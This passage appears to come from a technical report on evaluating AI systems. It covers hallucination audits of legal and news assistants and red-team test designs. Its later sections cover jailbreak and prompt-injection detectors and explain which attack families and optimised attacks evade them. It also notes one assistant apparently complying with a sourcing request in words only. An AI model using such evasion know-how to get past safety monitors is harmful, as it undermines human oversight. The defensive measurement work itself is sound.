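People with legal expertise labelled every answer by hand. They called an answer accurate if it was correct and cited relevant authority for its key claims, and a hallucination if it contained anything false or cited a source that didn't support the claim. They marked refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. A fourth labeller, working only from the written criteria, agreed with the original label on 85.4% of 48 answers (kappa 0.77).

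This standard of support is stricter than the one in FACTS Grounding. An answer that accurately summarises a case from the wrong jurisdiction would pass under FACTS Grounding but not under the standard Magesh and colleagues used. They also assessed support only for correct answers, so their hallucination rate combines the two cells for incorrect answers in the table above and can't be converted into a grounding rate.

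### What refusals do to the ranking

The last column below, worked out from the published rates, leaves incomplete answers out of the denominator.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated, share of all questions | Hallucinated, share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

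Ask Practical Law AI ties for the lowest hallucination rate if every question counts, but has the highest if only complete answers count, although the difference from Westlaw is then too small to be meaningful. It often could not answer because it searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, not cases and statutes. The last column makes all three tools look slightly worse than they were, because some of the incomplete answers were correct and only lacked citations.

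Both denominators are legitimate. A lawyer deciding how far to trust an answer needs the share of answers that are wrong. A firm estimating how many errors a tool will introduce over a year needs the share of all questions that get a wrong answer. Neither figure is enough without the refusal rate, since a tool that refused every question would have no hallucinations.

Changes in refusal rates can also distort trends. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that chatbots failed to respond to 31% of its news questions in August 2024 and 0% a year later. If a quarter of their answers had been false in both years, the share of questions with a false answer would still have risen from 17% to 25%.

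Answer length also affects the legal ranking. Excluding refusals, Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and those from Lexis+ AI averaged 219. Errors appeared in 21% of complete answers from Lexis+ AI. With the same chance of an error per word, Westlaw's rate would have been about 31%, but it was 44%, so length could explain a little under half of the gap.

Magesh and colleagues also found that the legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 without retrieval. The difference can't be attributed to retrieval alone, because they instructed GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably reduced its refusals and may have increased its errors.

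### Failures of retrieval and failures of generation

A wrong answer may mean that the search missed the right document, or that the model misused a good one. Let r be the share of questions for which the search finds what the model needs, e₁ the error rate for those questions, and e₀ the error rate for the rest. The overall error rate is

$$E=r\,e_1+(1-r)\,e_0$$

Suppose one product's search succeeds 80% of the time, and its answers are wrong 10% of the time when the search succeeds and 60% when it fails. Its overall error rate is 20%. A second product always finds the right document but misreads it 20% of the time. An auditor would see the same error rate for both, but a perfect search engine would halve the first product's errors without reducing the second's.

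The developer can separate the two by logging the retrieved passages, or by supplying the right document by hand and counting the errors that remain. Magesh and colleagues had less information, because the tools listed the documents they had retrieved but didn't show which passages reached the model. The researchers compared the lists with the answers and assigned each hallucination one or more likely causes. Multiplying the share of hallucinations assigned to each cause by the tool's hallucination rate gives the following approximate rates.

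| Likely cause, as a share of all questions | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| Source that doesn't apply (wrong court, overruled) | 6% | 8% | 6% |
| Reasoning error | 5% | 20% | 8% |

Westlaw's search seems to have failed about as often as the other tools' searches, and nearly all of its extra hallucinations involved reasoning errors. In one answer, it stated that a court had recognised the property rights of players in an online game, but the passage it cited described a statement by the defendant, the company that ran the game. In a typical retrieval failure, Lexis+ AI answered a question about the "moral wrong doctrine" with a source on moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term.

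The error in the middle row could have occurred at either stage. When Lexis+ AI answered a question about bankruptcy deadlines with a case about tax court deadlines, the excerpt given to the model may have left out the context, or the model may have failed to use it.

### Later legal tests

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), the main follow-up, compared lawyers with ChatGPT and three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) on 200 US legal research questions. In a Business Wire press release, Alexi reported 80% accuracy for its product, against 71% for the lawyers. According to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), all four AI products scored within four points of each other. With 200 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so the test gives little basis for ranking the four products.

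It also can't show whether the 2024 products have improved, because, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes, the market leaders are absent. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) adds that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. Vendors with poor scores have more reason to withdraw, so audits that need the vendor's consent tend to make the market look better than it is.

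### Four news assistants in 18 countries

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a much larger audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions came from real audience searches and weren't meant to trick the assistants.

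A total of 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers on five criteria: whether the answer was accurate, including its direct quotes; whether the cited sources supported the claims; whether the answer separated opinion from fact; whether it added opinions that weren't in the broadcaster's reporting; and whether it gave enough context for a non-expert. For each criterion, the journalists recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. A significant accuracy issue was an error that could materially mislead a reader.

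45% of answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20%. The accuracy column below uses the published counts for factual accuracy and excludes the separate rating for quotes.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
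| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had the worst sourcing and the fewest significant factual errors, so a single ranking by "errors" would depend entirely on which kind the tester counted. (With quotes included, all four assistants were between 18% and 22% on accuracy.)

Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, which counted as a significant issue and accounted for much of its sourcing problem. Magesh and colleagues would have called such answers incomplete. About half of Gemini's answers with links still had a significant sourcing issue.

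The wording of the prompts may have contributed to Gemini's sourcing problems. Each prompt asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible. In 54% of its answers, Gemini credited information to a source without a link that would confirm it, while no other assistant did so in more than 4%. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have been complying with the request in words only. If so, its sourcing might look better on questions that don't name a broadcaster.

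### Testing grounding on purpose

Ordinary questions rarely reach the situations in which a retrieval system is most likely to fail, so a red team creates them. For the housing office's assistant, a test might include these conditions:

| Condition | What the tester sets up | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable question | No document contains the answer | Says that the documents don't cover it |
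| False premise | The question assumes a rule that doesn't exist | Corrects the assumption |
| Conflicting documents | The collection holds both last year's and this year's rent limit | Uses the current limit or points out the conflict |
| Planted document | A test page contains a false statement | Doesn't repeat the statement as fact |

Each condition needs ordinary questions as a control, because a system that rejected every premise would score perfectly on false ones. Gemini rejected a true premise in the news audit when it was asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. It replied that this was a misconception, although two astronauts had spent nine months in orbit instead of the planned eight days.

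The tester should report a rate for each condition, because a combined rate depends on the mix of questions. Suppose one assistant errs on 2% of ordinary questions and 40% of unanswerable ones, while another errs on 10% of both. If a tenth of the questions are unanswerable, the first assistant's combined error rate is 5.8%, which is lower than the second's 10%. If half are unanswerable, the first assistant's rate is 21%, about twice the second's.

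How refusals should be scored also depends on the test condition. Magesh and colleagues counted a refusal as correct if it stated that no relevant sources had been found, but only for questions with a false premise. This is reasonable, but it makes accuracy on those questions, which was the highest of any type, hard to compare with accuracy on the rest. The group is also small, so a tool that made no mistakes on 22 such questions could still have a true error rate of up to 15%.

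*Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026), a Polish replication of the news study, reports results for 60 questions put to each of three assistants. It gives separate rates by type of publication, not by adversarial condition. Significant problems affected 46% of answers overall, but the rate varied from 33% for answers based on national newspapers to 44% for local newspapers, 60% for specialist magazines and 67% for luxury women's magazines.

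The total is almost the same as the original study's 45%, but the results for individual assistants changed. ChatGPT's rate rose from 36% to 55%, and Gemini's fell from 76% to 57%. With 60 questions per assistant, each of these 19-point differences has a margin of error of about 13 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain them. The similar totals are therefore weaker evidence of a stable error rate than they appear.

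### Questions built on propaganda

A test from August 2026 comes closer to red teaming. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot corrected the premise, as did Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results.

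Across all the questions, chatbots debunked the false narrative about three quarters of the time. NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines, a baseline that most audits lack. Search engines failed to challenge the narrative more often than chatbots but less often than AI summaries. The criterion for search was lenient, since a page of results failed only if all its relevant links gave false information. This makes the chatbots' lead over search more convincing, but it may also make the summaries look worse by comparison than they should.

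Propagandists had published the false articles for people and machines to find, so the articles were in effect planted documents. But the testers couldn't control whether a given product retrieved them, so a correct answer might mean that the model recognised a false source or that its search never found one.

Microsoft Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so the finding that its summaries mostly failed to debunk false claims is based on at most 14 answers.

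Google disputed the methodology, telling NPR that many "failed" answers offered useful context and links, and that such queries are rare and don't represent normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Both objections are fair if the results are read as an error rate for everyday searches, but the rarity of the queries is a weak objection to a test of deliberate manipulation.

### Changing products, hard questions and interested raters

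After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. Google had also updated some of its responses. Repeating the same 30 questions would now produce better results even if the products were no better at handling new propaganda. A later audit needs new questions of the same kind, preferably with a few old ones to show how much the vendor has patched.

Answers can change without any such intervention. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Most answers to many of the questions were reliable, but in a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent. Auditors who ask each question only once can't tell a constant error from an occasional one.

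People also keep citing published rates after the products they describe have changed. ChatGPT's default model had changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5 by the time the news study appeared in October 2025. The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

Even the trend within the study is uncertain. On BBC questions, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% six months later. The drop is too large to be chance, but the second round used different questions, probably with fewer fast-moving stories, and tested the free versions of some assistants whose paid versions the BBC had tested before.

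The choice of questions limits what both main audits can establish. Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions and didn't intend their rates to estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations. They were testing whether retrieval had eliminated hallucinations, and a few dozen clear errors are enough to show that it had not. When LexisNexis released a second version of its tool, it said it promised hallucination-free linked citations, not perfection. The audit's results are compatible with that promise if it means only that each link leads to a real document.

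The news study used more typical questions, but only 30 of them. Excluding sourcing problems, the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 9% when the question was how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup to 48% when it was whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Because there were so few questions and results varied so much between them, the 2,709 answers give a much less precise estimate for news questions in general than one would expect from so many answers.

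Raters who know which company made a product may be biased for or against it. The EBU hid the assistants' names, although a journalist might still recognise one by its style, such as Perplexity's long lists of sources. Hiding names protects the comparison between assistants, but the raters' shared interests could still bias the overall rate. They all worked for broadcasters, which compete with these assistants for audiences and want more control over how AI companies use their content. Project teams checked every significant issue that a journalist had flagged, which would remove some unfair verdicts but is less likely to find errors that everyone had missed.

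An automated judge avoids this problem but has the ones described in earlier sections. Forum AI, a start-up, put more than 3,100 news questions to four chatbots and graded the answers with its own model. Forum AI found that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% contained a factual error, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. The gap comes from verdicts on bias and sources, which are harder to check than facts. Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude was one of the four, said it would welcome the chance to review the underlying data.

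## Jailbreak detectors on real user traffic: high AUROC and missed attacks

A guardrail's false-positive rate depends on which harmless prompts the tester runs through it. Tehabsim and colleagues measured the size of this effect for jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal signals. They tested four such detectors on four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna), using published prompts from twelve families of attack.

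- **MTK** compares a prompt's internal representation, layer by layer, with those of 1,600 stored reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious, and flags unusual patterns.
- **GradSafe** compares the prompt's gradients, which describe how the model's output responds to small changes in its parameters, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- **HiddenDetect** measures how closely the model's internal state resembles its state when it is about to refuse.
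- **The linear probe** is a simple classifier trained on the internal states of MTK's reference prompts.

The baseline was perplexity, which needs only the text of the prompt and flags passages with very improbable wording.

### Setting a threshold

Each detector gives a prompt x a score s(x), and the tester chooses how many false positives to accept. If that share is α and C is a set of harmless calibration prompts, the threshold is

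$$\tau_\alpha=Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x):x\in C\}\big)$$

where Q is the quantile, here the score that only a share α of the calibration prompts exceed. The detector flags any prompt that scores above τ. Attacks play no part in the calculation.

Suppose the housing office calibrates a detector on 20 neatly written, harmless sample questions, and the highest scores are 0.62, 0.48, 0.45 and 0.41. A 5% false-positive rate allows one question in 20 to exceed the threshold, so the office sets it at 0.48. Real tenants' messages are hurried and full of odd formatting, and the highest scores among the first 20 harmless ones are 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.51 and 0.47. Four exceed 0.48, so the false-positive rate is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.66 brings the rate back to 5%, but the detector will then miss an attack that scores 0.60, which it would have caught at the old threshold.

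Tehabsim and colleagues found the same pattern. They calibrated each detector on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and applied the thresholds to real users' prompts. Most of these came from *ToxicChat* (2023), a sample of messages people typed into an online demo of Vicuna in spring 2023. MTK's threshold, set to give a 5% false positive rate on Dolly, gave a rate of 11.6% to 27.2% on the ToxicChat messages, depending on the model. The table below gives the results for all five detectors on Llama 2.

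| Detector | False positives on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

Chance explains only a little of this. With 200 calibration prompts, the ten highest scores determine the threshold, and chance could plausibly raise the false-positive rate to about 9%. Sixteen of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded that. The small calibration set isn't the cause either, since MTK had fewer false positives when calibrated on equally small samples from ToxicChat.

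Part of the effect is specific to Dolly. MTK and the linear probe use other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, so new Dolly prompts closely resemble those examples and get low scores. But GradSafe and perplexity, which don't have this problem, also exceeded 5% on all four models.

Other kinds of detector have similar trouble. *SpecGuard* (2026) reports that the signal from its detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model, still worked after the harmless traffic changed, but the detector's threshold did not. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that updating the underlying model can also shift the false-positive rate while barely changing AUROC.

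Recalibrating on ToxicChat brought MTK's false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but MTK then caught fewer attacks, as the last column of the table shows. On Llama 2, it caught 39 of the 42 prompts in the nanoGCG family with the Dolly threshold and 18 with the new one. The Dolly result is close to the 95% detection rate that MTK's developers had published, so that rate seems to depend on a threshold that would flag almost a quarter of ordinary messages.

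Recalibration can leave a detector catching almost nothing. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found this when testing ProtectAI-v2, a prompt-injection detector, on attacks hidden in documents. Harmless documents scored so high that the threshold had to be set to its maximum to keep false positives at 1%, and the detector then missed 98% to 99% of the attacks.

### Why the AUROC looked good

Subtracting the AUROC from 1 gives the share of harmless prompts that outscore an attack, averaged over the attacks. On Llama 2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for a family of attacks called SAA, so on average 5.8% of harmless prompts outscored an SAA prompt. Despite this high AUROC, a threshold that flags only 5% of harmless prompts is slightly too high to catch an attack that 5.8% of them outscore.

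If every SAA prompt had this average score, the detector would catch none of them at a 5% false-positive rate and all of them at 6%. The actual results were close to this, with MTK catching 11.4% of SAA prompts at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%. Tehabsim and colleagues measured false positives on 500 harmless prompts, so these rates correspond to 27 and 38 flagged prompts. Nearly nine tenths of the attacks scored between those two thresholds, along with 11 of the harmless prompts.

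The scores probably cluster because the published SAA prompts all contain the same harmful request and differ mainly in the text the attack appends. If the scores for attacks and harmless prompts had instead followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.942 would imply a true-positive rate of about 73% at the same setting, which is very different from the actual result.

An AUROC of 0.942 is compatible with any true-positive rate from 0% to 99% at a 5% false-positive rate. This is because AUROC averages the true-positive rate over all false-positive rates, and 95% of that range lies above 5%. The table below shows how little AUROC indicated about MTK's performance on Llama 2.

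| Attack family | AUROC | Caught at the 5% setting |
|---|---|---|
| IJP (jailbreaks collected from the internet) | 0.981 | 96.3% |
| AutoDAN | 0.969 | 93.6% |
| SAA | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| PAIR | 0.936 | 76.8% |
| DrAttack | 0.922 | 58.4% |
| Zulu (translation) | 0.902 | 3.4% |

The 11.4% detection rate is unstable. With 27 false positives in 500, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate is 3.7% to 7.7%, which covers almost the whole range of false-positive rates over which detection rises from 11% to 100%. A slightly different calibration sample could have produced a very high detection rate. The low detection rate on Llama 3 is more reliable. MTK caught 0.2% of SAA prompts on that model, with an AUROC of 0.918.

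To check that the single repeated request wasn't responsible, Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 new prompts from different harmful requests with the same kind of appended text. MTK caught 11.2% of them on Llama 2 and 0.7% on Llama 3. When they removed the appended text, it caught 93.5% and 96.9%. The text therefore hid requests that the detector would otherwise have recognised. (On Mistral, MTK caught nearly all of the prompts either way.)

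Some misses have a different cause, and changing the threshold cannot fix them. HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.09 for SAA on Llama 3, so it nearly always scored the attacks lower than harmless prompts.

### One false alarm in a hundred

For a service that receives 100,000 harmless messages a day, a 5% false positive rate means 5,000 false alarms a day. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore also tested a 1% rate. The best internal detector, the linear probe on Llama 3, caught an average of 41.6% of attacks across the twelve families. MTK had the highest average AUROC, 0.962 on Llama 3, but caught 17.4%.

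On Llama 2, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.574, not much better than guessing, while MTK's AUROC was 0.935. Yet at the 1% setting, perplexity caught 17.1% of attacks to MTK's 12.5%, with fewer false positives. Perplexity ranks fluent attacks badly, but it gives extremely high scores to the garbled text in a few attack families and catches every SAA prompt on three of the four models. A detector that fails against most attacks can therefore still be a good second check.

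### The mix of attacks

The averages above give each attack family equal weight, and by that measure MTK catches 57.0% of attacks on Llama 2 at the 5% setting. Pooling all 3,272 attack prompts lowers the figure to 51%, because MTK misses most SAA and Zulu prompts, and those families are among the largest, with 500 prompts each. MTK would catch 96% of attacks in a test set of only IJP prompts and 3% in one of only Zulu prompts.

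Each of these figures is correct for a particular mix of attacks. The family sizes were not chosen to match what attackers do, and attackers can change their mix once they notice what works. Someone who tried one prompt from each family would probably soon find a family that the detector often misses. At the 5% setting, 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model caught less than 20% of the prompts in at least one family of 50 or more, even though the AUROC for that family was 0.85 or higher.

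### Teaching the detector one family

An obvious remedy is to give the detector examples of the attacks it misses. To test this, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA and recalibrated the threshold. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. Each cell below gives the share of SAA prompts caught, followed by the average share for the other eleven families.

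| Model | Original references | Ordinary replacements | SAA-like replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4% / 61% | 0% / 56% | 71% / 56% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% / 79% | 0.2% / 79% | 100% / 73% |
| Mistral | 44% / 47% | 36% / 42% | 32% / 10% |
| Vicuna | 1% / 56% | 1% / 56% | 100% / 49% |

On Llama 3 and Vicuna, the SAA-like examples closed the gap but lowered detection of the other families by six or seven points. Average detection across all twelve families on Llama 3 still rose from 72% to 75%, despite the loss on eleven of them. On Llama 2, the ordinary replacements reduced detection of the other families by just as much, so that loss can't be attributed to the SAA-like examples. The change produced very poor results on Mistral.

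MTK's method helps explain these effects. At each layer, it ranks the reference prompts by their closeness to the new prompt and counts how many malicious ones come before the nearest harmless ones. It then flags patterns that are unusual for harmless prompts. On three of the models, SAA prompts had fewer malicious references ahead of the harmless ones than real harmless prompts did, so they looked more harmless by this measure until there were SAA-like references nearby.

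When Tehabsim and colleagues randomly redrew the reference prompts and kept the attacks fixed, detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. MTK's published code fixes one random seed per model. Among about 50 seeds tried, those seeds ranked first by average AUROC on three models and second on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about why, but seeds chosen without looking at the results would almost never rank this high on all four models, so the published scores are probably near the top of what the method achieves.

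### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Many tests of false positives use prompts that are harmless but sound dangerous, such as a shop owner's question about common shoplifting methods. *OR-Bench* (2024) is a large collection of such prompts. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), MTK's developers Zhang, Zhao and colleagues set each detector's threshold for 5% false positives on Dolly and then ran it on OR-Bench. MTK flagged 2% of the prompts, GradSafe flagged 9%, and SelfDefend, which uses another language model to screen the prompt, flagged 55%.

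A quarter of MTK's harmless references come from OR-Bench, which gave it an advantage. Even if we accept the 2%, it doesn't predict how often the detector flags ordinary users' messages. MTK flagged 23.6% of ToxicChat messages on the same model, Llama 2, with a threshold set in nearly the same way.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested detectors of requests for help with cyberattacks. Their chosen probe flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary coding prompts, compared with 0.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier. But the probe flagged fewer of the harmless security questions that resemble attacks, 6.7% compared with 14.1%.

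A set of hard prompts tests whether a detector can tell a dangerous purpose from alarming words, while ordinary traffic determines how many users it will wrongly flag. If one prompt in 1,000 were a hard security question, then for every million prompts the DeepMind probe would raise about 7,000 false alarms on ordinary prompts and only 67 on hard ones. This is why Kramár and colleagues weighted errors on ordinary prompts 25 times as heavily as errors on hard ones when they chose thresholds. A company whose customers are security researchers would need different weights.

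False positive rates also vary between hard sets of harmless prompts. One safeguard in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an instruction that primes the model to refuse, caused refusals on 39% of one set of harmless prompts and 86% of a sample from OR-Bench. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) set a linear probe's threshold using harmless requests with violent-sounding words. The probe then flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, while the models refused only 4% of the same requests.

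A detector can achieve a low false-positive rate by flagging almost nothing. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that a detector called JBShield flagged one of 1,805 harmless prompts while Llama Guard flagged 33, and attributes the difference to JBShield's more permissive rule. A fair comparison sets detectors to the same false-positive rate. Mishra and colleagues compared a linear probe with the model's own refusals in this way. The typical model refused 32% of reworded harmful requests and about 4.5% of harmless ones. At the same false-positive rate, the probe caught 31% of the reworded harmful requests, so it was no better than the model's own refusals.

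### Attacks detected and harm prevented

Tehabsim and colleagues used only published prompts as attacks, and none was designed to evade the detectors. Attackers who know the detector evade it much more often. When Zhang and colleagues optimised attacks on Llama 2 against each detector, GradSafe caught 12% of them and HiddenDetect caught 4%. MTK still caught 76%, but its developers also designed the attack used to test it, and outsiders might find a stronger one.

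The four models are also old and small, but the gap between AUROC and detection rate persists on a newer one. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, report that a probe on Gemma 4 12B had an AUROC of 0.960 on one set of jailbreaks but detected 7.8% of them at a 1% false positive rate. Since GradSafe and HiddenDetect needed adapting for some models, the results of Tehabsim and colleagues are better evidence that detectors with a high AUROC can miss most attacks than of which detector is best.

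Some of the false positives may have been real attacks. The second source of user prompts, *WildChat* (2024), is a collection of automatically labelled ChatGPT conversations, and some users pasted in jailbreaks they had found online. MTK flagged 20% of the supposedly harmless WildChat prompts on Llama 2. For the actual false positive rate to be 5%, about 16% of those prompts would have to be mislabelled attacks, all of them flagged. That seems unlikely, especially as removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed little. The thresholds also failed on ToxicChat, which four researchers labelled by hand.

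Detecting an attack prompt prevents harm only if the model would have given a harmful answer. Many of the 850 new SAA prompts, for instance, may not work, because they reuse text that SAA's developers had optimised for other requests. Zhang and colleagues estimate the share of attacks that both succeed and escape detection by multiplying the success rate by the share missed, which assumes that the two are unrelated. If half of all attacks work and the detector misses half, the formula gives 25%, but the true figure would be 0% if the detector caught all the working attacks, or 50% if it caught only the ones that fail. A tester can find the true figure only by running each missed prompt on the model and judging the answer.

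## Prompt-attack classifiers on data they were not trained on

Tehabsim and colleagues found that a guardrail's false-positive rate can rise when the harmless traffic changes. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found that a guardrail's detection rate can also fall when the attacks come from a source missing from its training data. Fomin works for Zenity, an AI security company, and compares a new classifier with other developers' guardrails, so those comparisons need more caution than the finding about detection rates.

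The classifiers are linear probes, which read a language model's internal state at the end of the user's message. Fomin trained them on 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts, of which 47% were malicious. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden information.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

The usual test is five-fold cross-validation. The tester shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, trains the classifier on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been used for testing. In each round, the test prompts are not in the training data, but they come from the same datasets.

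One of the datasets, Mosscap, contains about 10,000 attempts to extract a password, and every prompt includes the same instruction from the operator to keep the password secret. A classifier that flagged this instruction would score 100% on new Mosscap prompts without learning anything about attacks, and it would also flag a harmless question put to the same assistant. Fomin merged one very small dataset into Mosscap, leaving 17 datasets. Of these, 11 are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier can label their prompts correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from.

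In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the tester trains on 16 datasets, tests on the one left out, and repeats this until each dataset has been left out once. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 on the left-out datasets. The share of pairs in which a harmless prompt outscored a malicious one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The gap was 8.0 points on Gemma 3 27B, and 15.4 and 16.5 points on two small Qwen 3.5 models. (The printed AUROCs for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points, not 16.5.)

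The AUROC of 0.912 combines scores from 17 separately trained classifiers. If their scores are on different scales, combining them lowers the AUROC even when each classifier ranks its own prompts well. The results for single datasets avoid this problem. The table below gives the accuracy on Llama for the six datasets that have official test prompts.

| Dataset | New prompts from a training dataset | Whole dataset left out |
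|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (half malicious) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (all malicious) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (40% malicious) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron emails (all harmless) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (37% malicious) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (30% malicious) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

For the Enron emails, the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. The Jayavibhav result is the clearest sign of poor ranking, because even the best threshold for that dataset would have raised its F1 by less than a point. The gap also appears in datasets with more than one kind of label. Across five of these, accuracy was 12.5 points lower when the tested dataset was left out of training.

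Leaving one dataset out of training can still be too easy a test if a similar one stays in. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, and when Fomin left out both at once, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%.

The test can also be too harsh, because datasets define attacks differently. BIPIA is a benchmark of instructions hidden in emails, tables and code. *Confidently Wrong* excludes many of its attacks because they only ask for something harmless, such as a book recommendation, and a guardrail is arguably right to let them through. Fomin doesn't mention excluding such attacks, and the probe's accuracy on BIPIA was 63%. Some of those errors may be disagreements about what counts as an attack, which a better classifier couldn't resolve.

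### Looking for shortcuts

To check how recognisable the datasets are, Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing at random among the 18 datasets and about 14% for always naming the largest. This classifier used the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal state into many features, each ideally representing one concept. With the raw internal state, which the main probe uses, accuracy was 89.1%.

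Datasets on different subjects will always be easy to tell apart, so this doesn't prove that the attack classifier relies on their identity. Fomin therefore tested individual features. If w_j is the weight of feature j in the full classifier, and w_j^(−i) is its weight after retraining without dataset i, the feature's retention is

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A feature that keeps most of its weight whichever dataset is left out has a retention near 1. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or less. By that rule, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama, and 22 of 50 were on Gemma. One feature looked useful because it was active far more often on malicious prompts, but it kept only 3% of its weight without the Jayavibhav dataset.

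The cutoff is arbitrary, and moving it from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the share of shortcuts on Llama from 14% to 56%. The test also can't distinguish a shortcut from a real sign of attack that appears in only one dataset. Six of the shortcuts come from Mosscap, the only dataset devoted to extracting secrets, so some of these may be real signs of attack.

Removing the 14 shortcuts changed the average AUROC on mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, because other features carried similar information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

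Seven standard remedies did little for accuracy on left-out datasets:

- Training the classifier to hide which dataset a prompt came from added 0.4 points.
- Removing the 16 directions in the internal state that best identified the dataset cost 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions cost almost nothing, so the directions that identify datasets also seem to help identify attacks.
- Three ways of reweighting the training prompts cost between 0.5 and 1.0 points, and balancing the two classes made no real difference.
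- Deleting the 22 shortcut features on Gemma added 0.7 points.

These averages combine large gains and large losses. Removing the 16 directions raised detection by 21 points on one dataset of injections and lowered it by 34 on another.

An audit of PIGuard, a released prompt-injection detector, gives more direct evidence that training data matters. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's published training data. At a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard caught 97.9% of BIPIA's injections, and 95.1% when Liu used only attack texts missing from the training data. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, it caught 2.1%. Testing on unseen BIPIA attacks therefore revealed almost none of this drop in detection.

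PIGuard's developers had also trained it on 53 of the 62 attacks in a third collection, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. Liu placed all 62 inside a simulated shop's records. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the records containing an attack it had been trained on and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine, so training on an attack's wording didn't help once the surrounding text changed.

### One guardrail, four sets of instructions

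A general-purpose language model can act as a guardrail without training on attacks, but its performance depends on its instructions. Fomin tested Llama 3.1 8B with four versions of the instructions, each on the same 10,054 prompts, a mix of indirect injections and harmless text.

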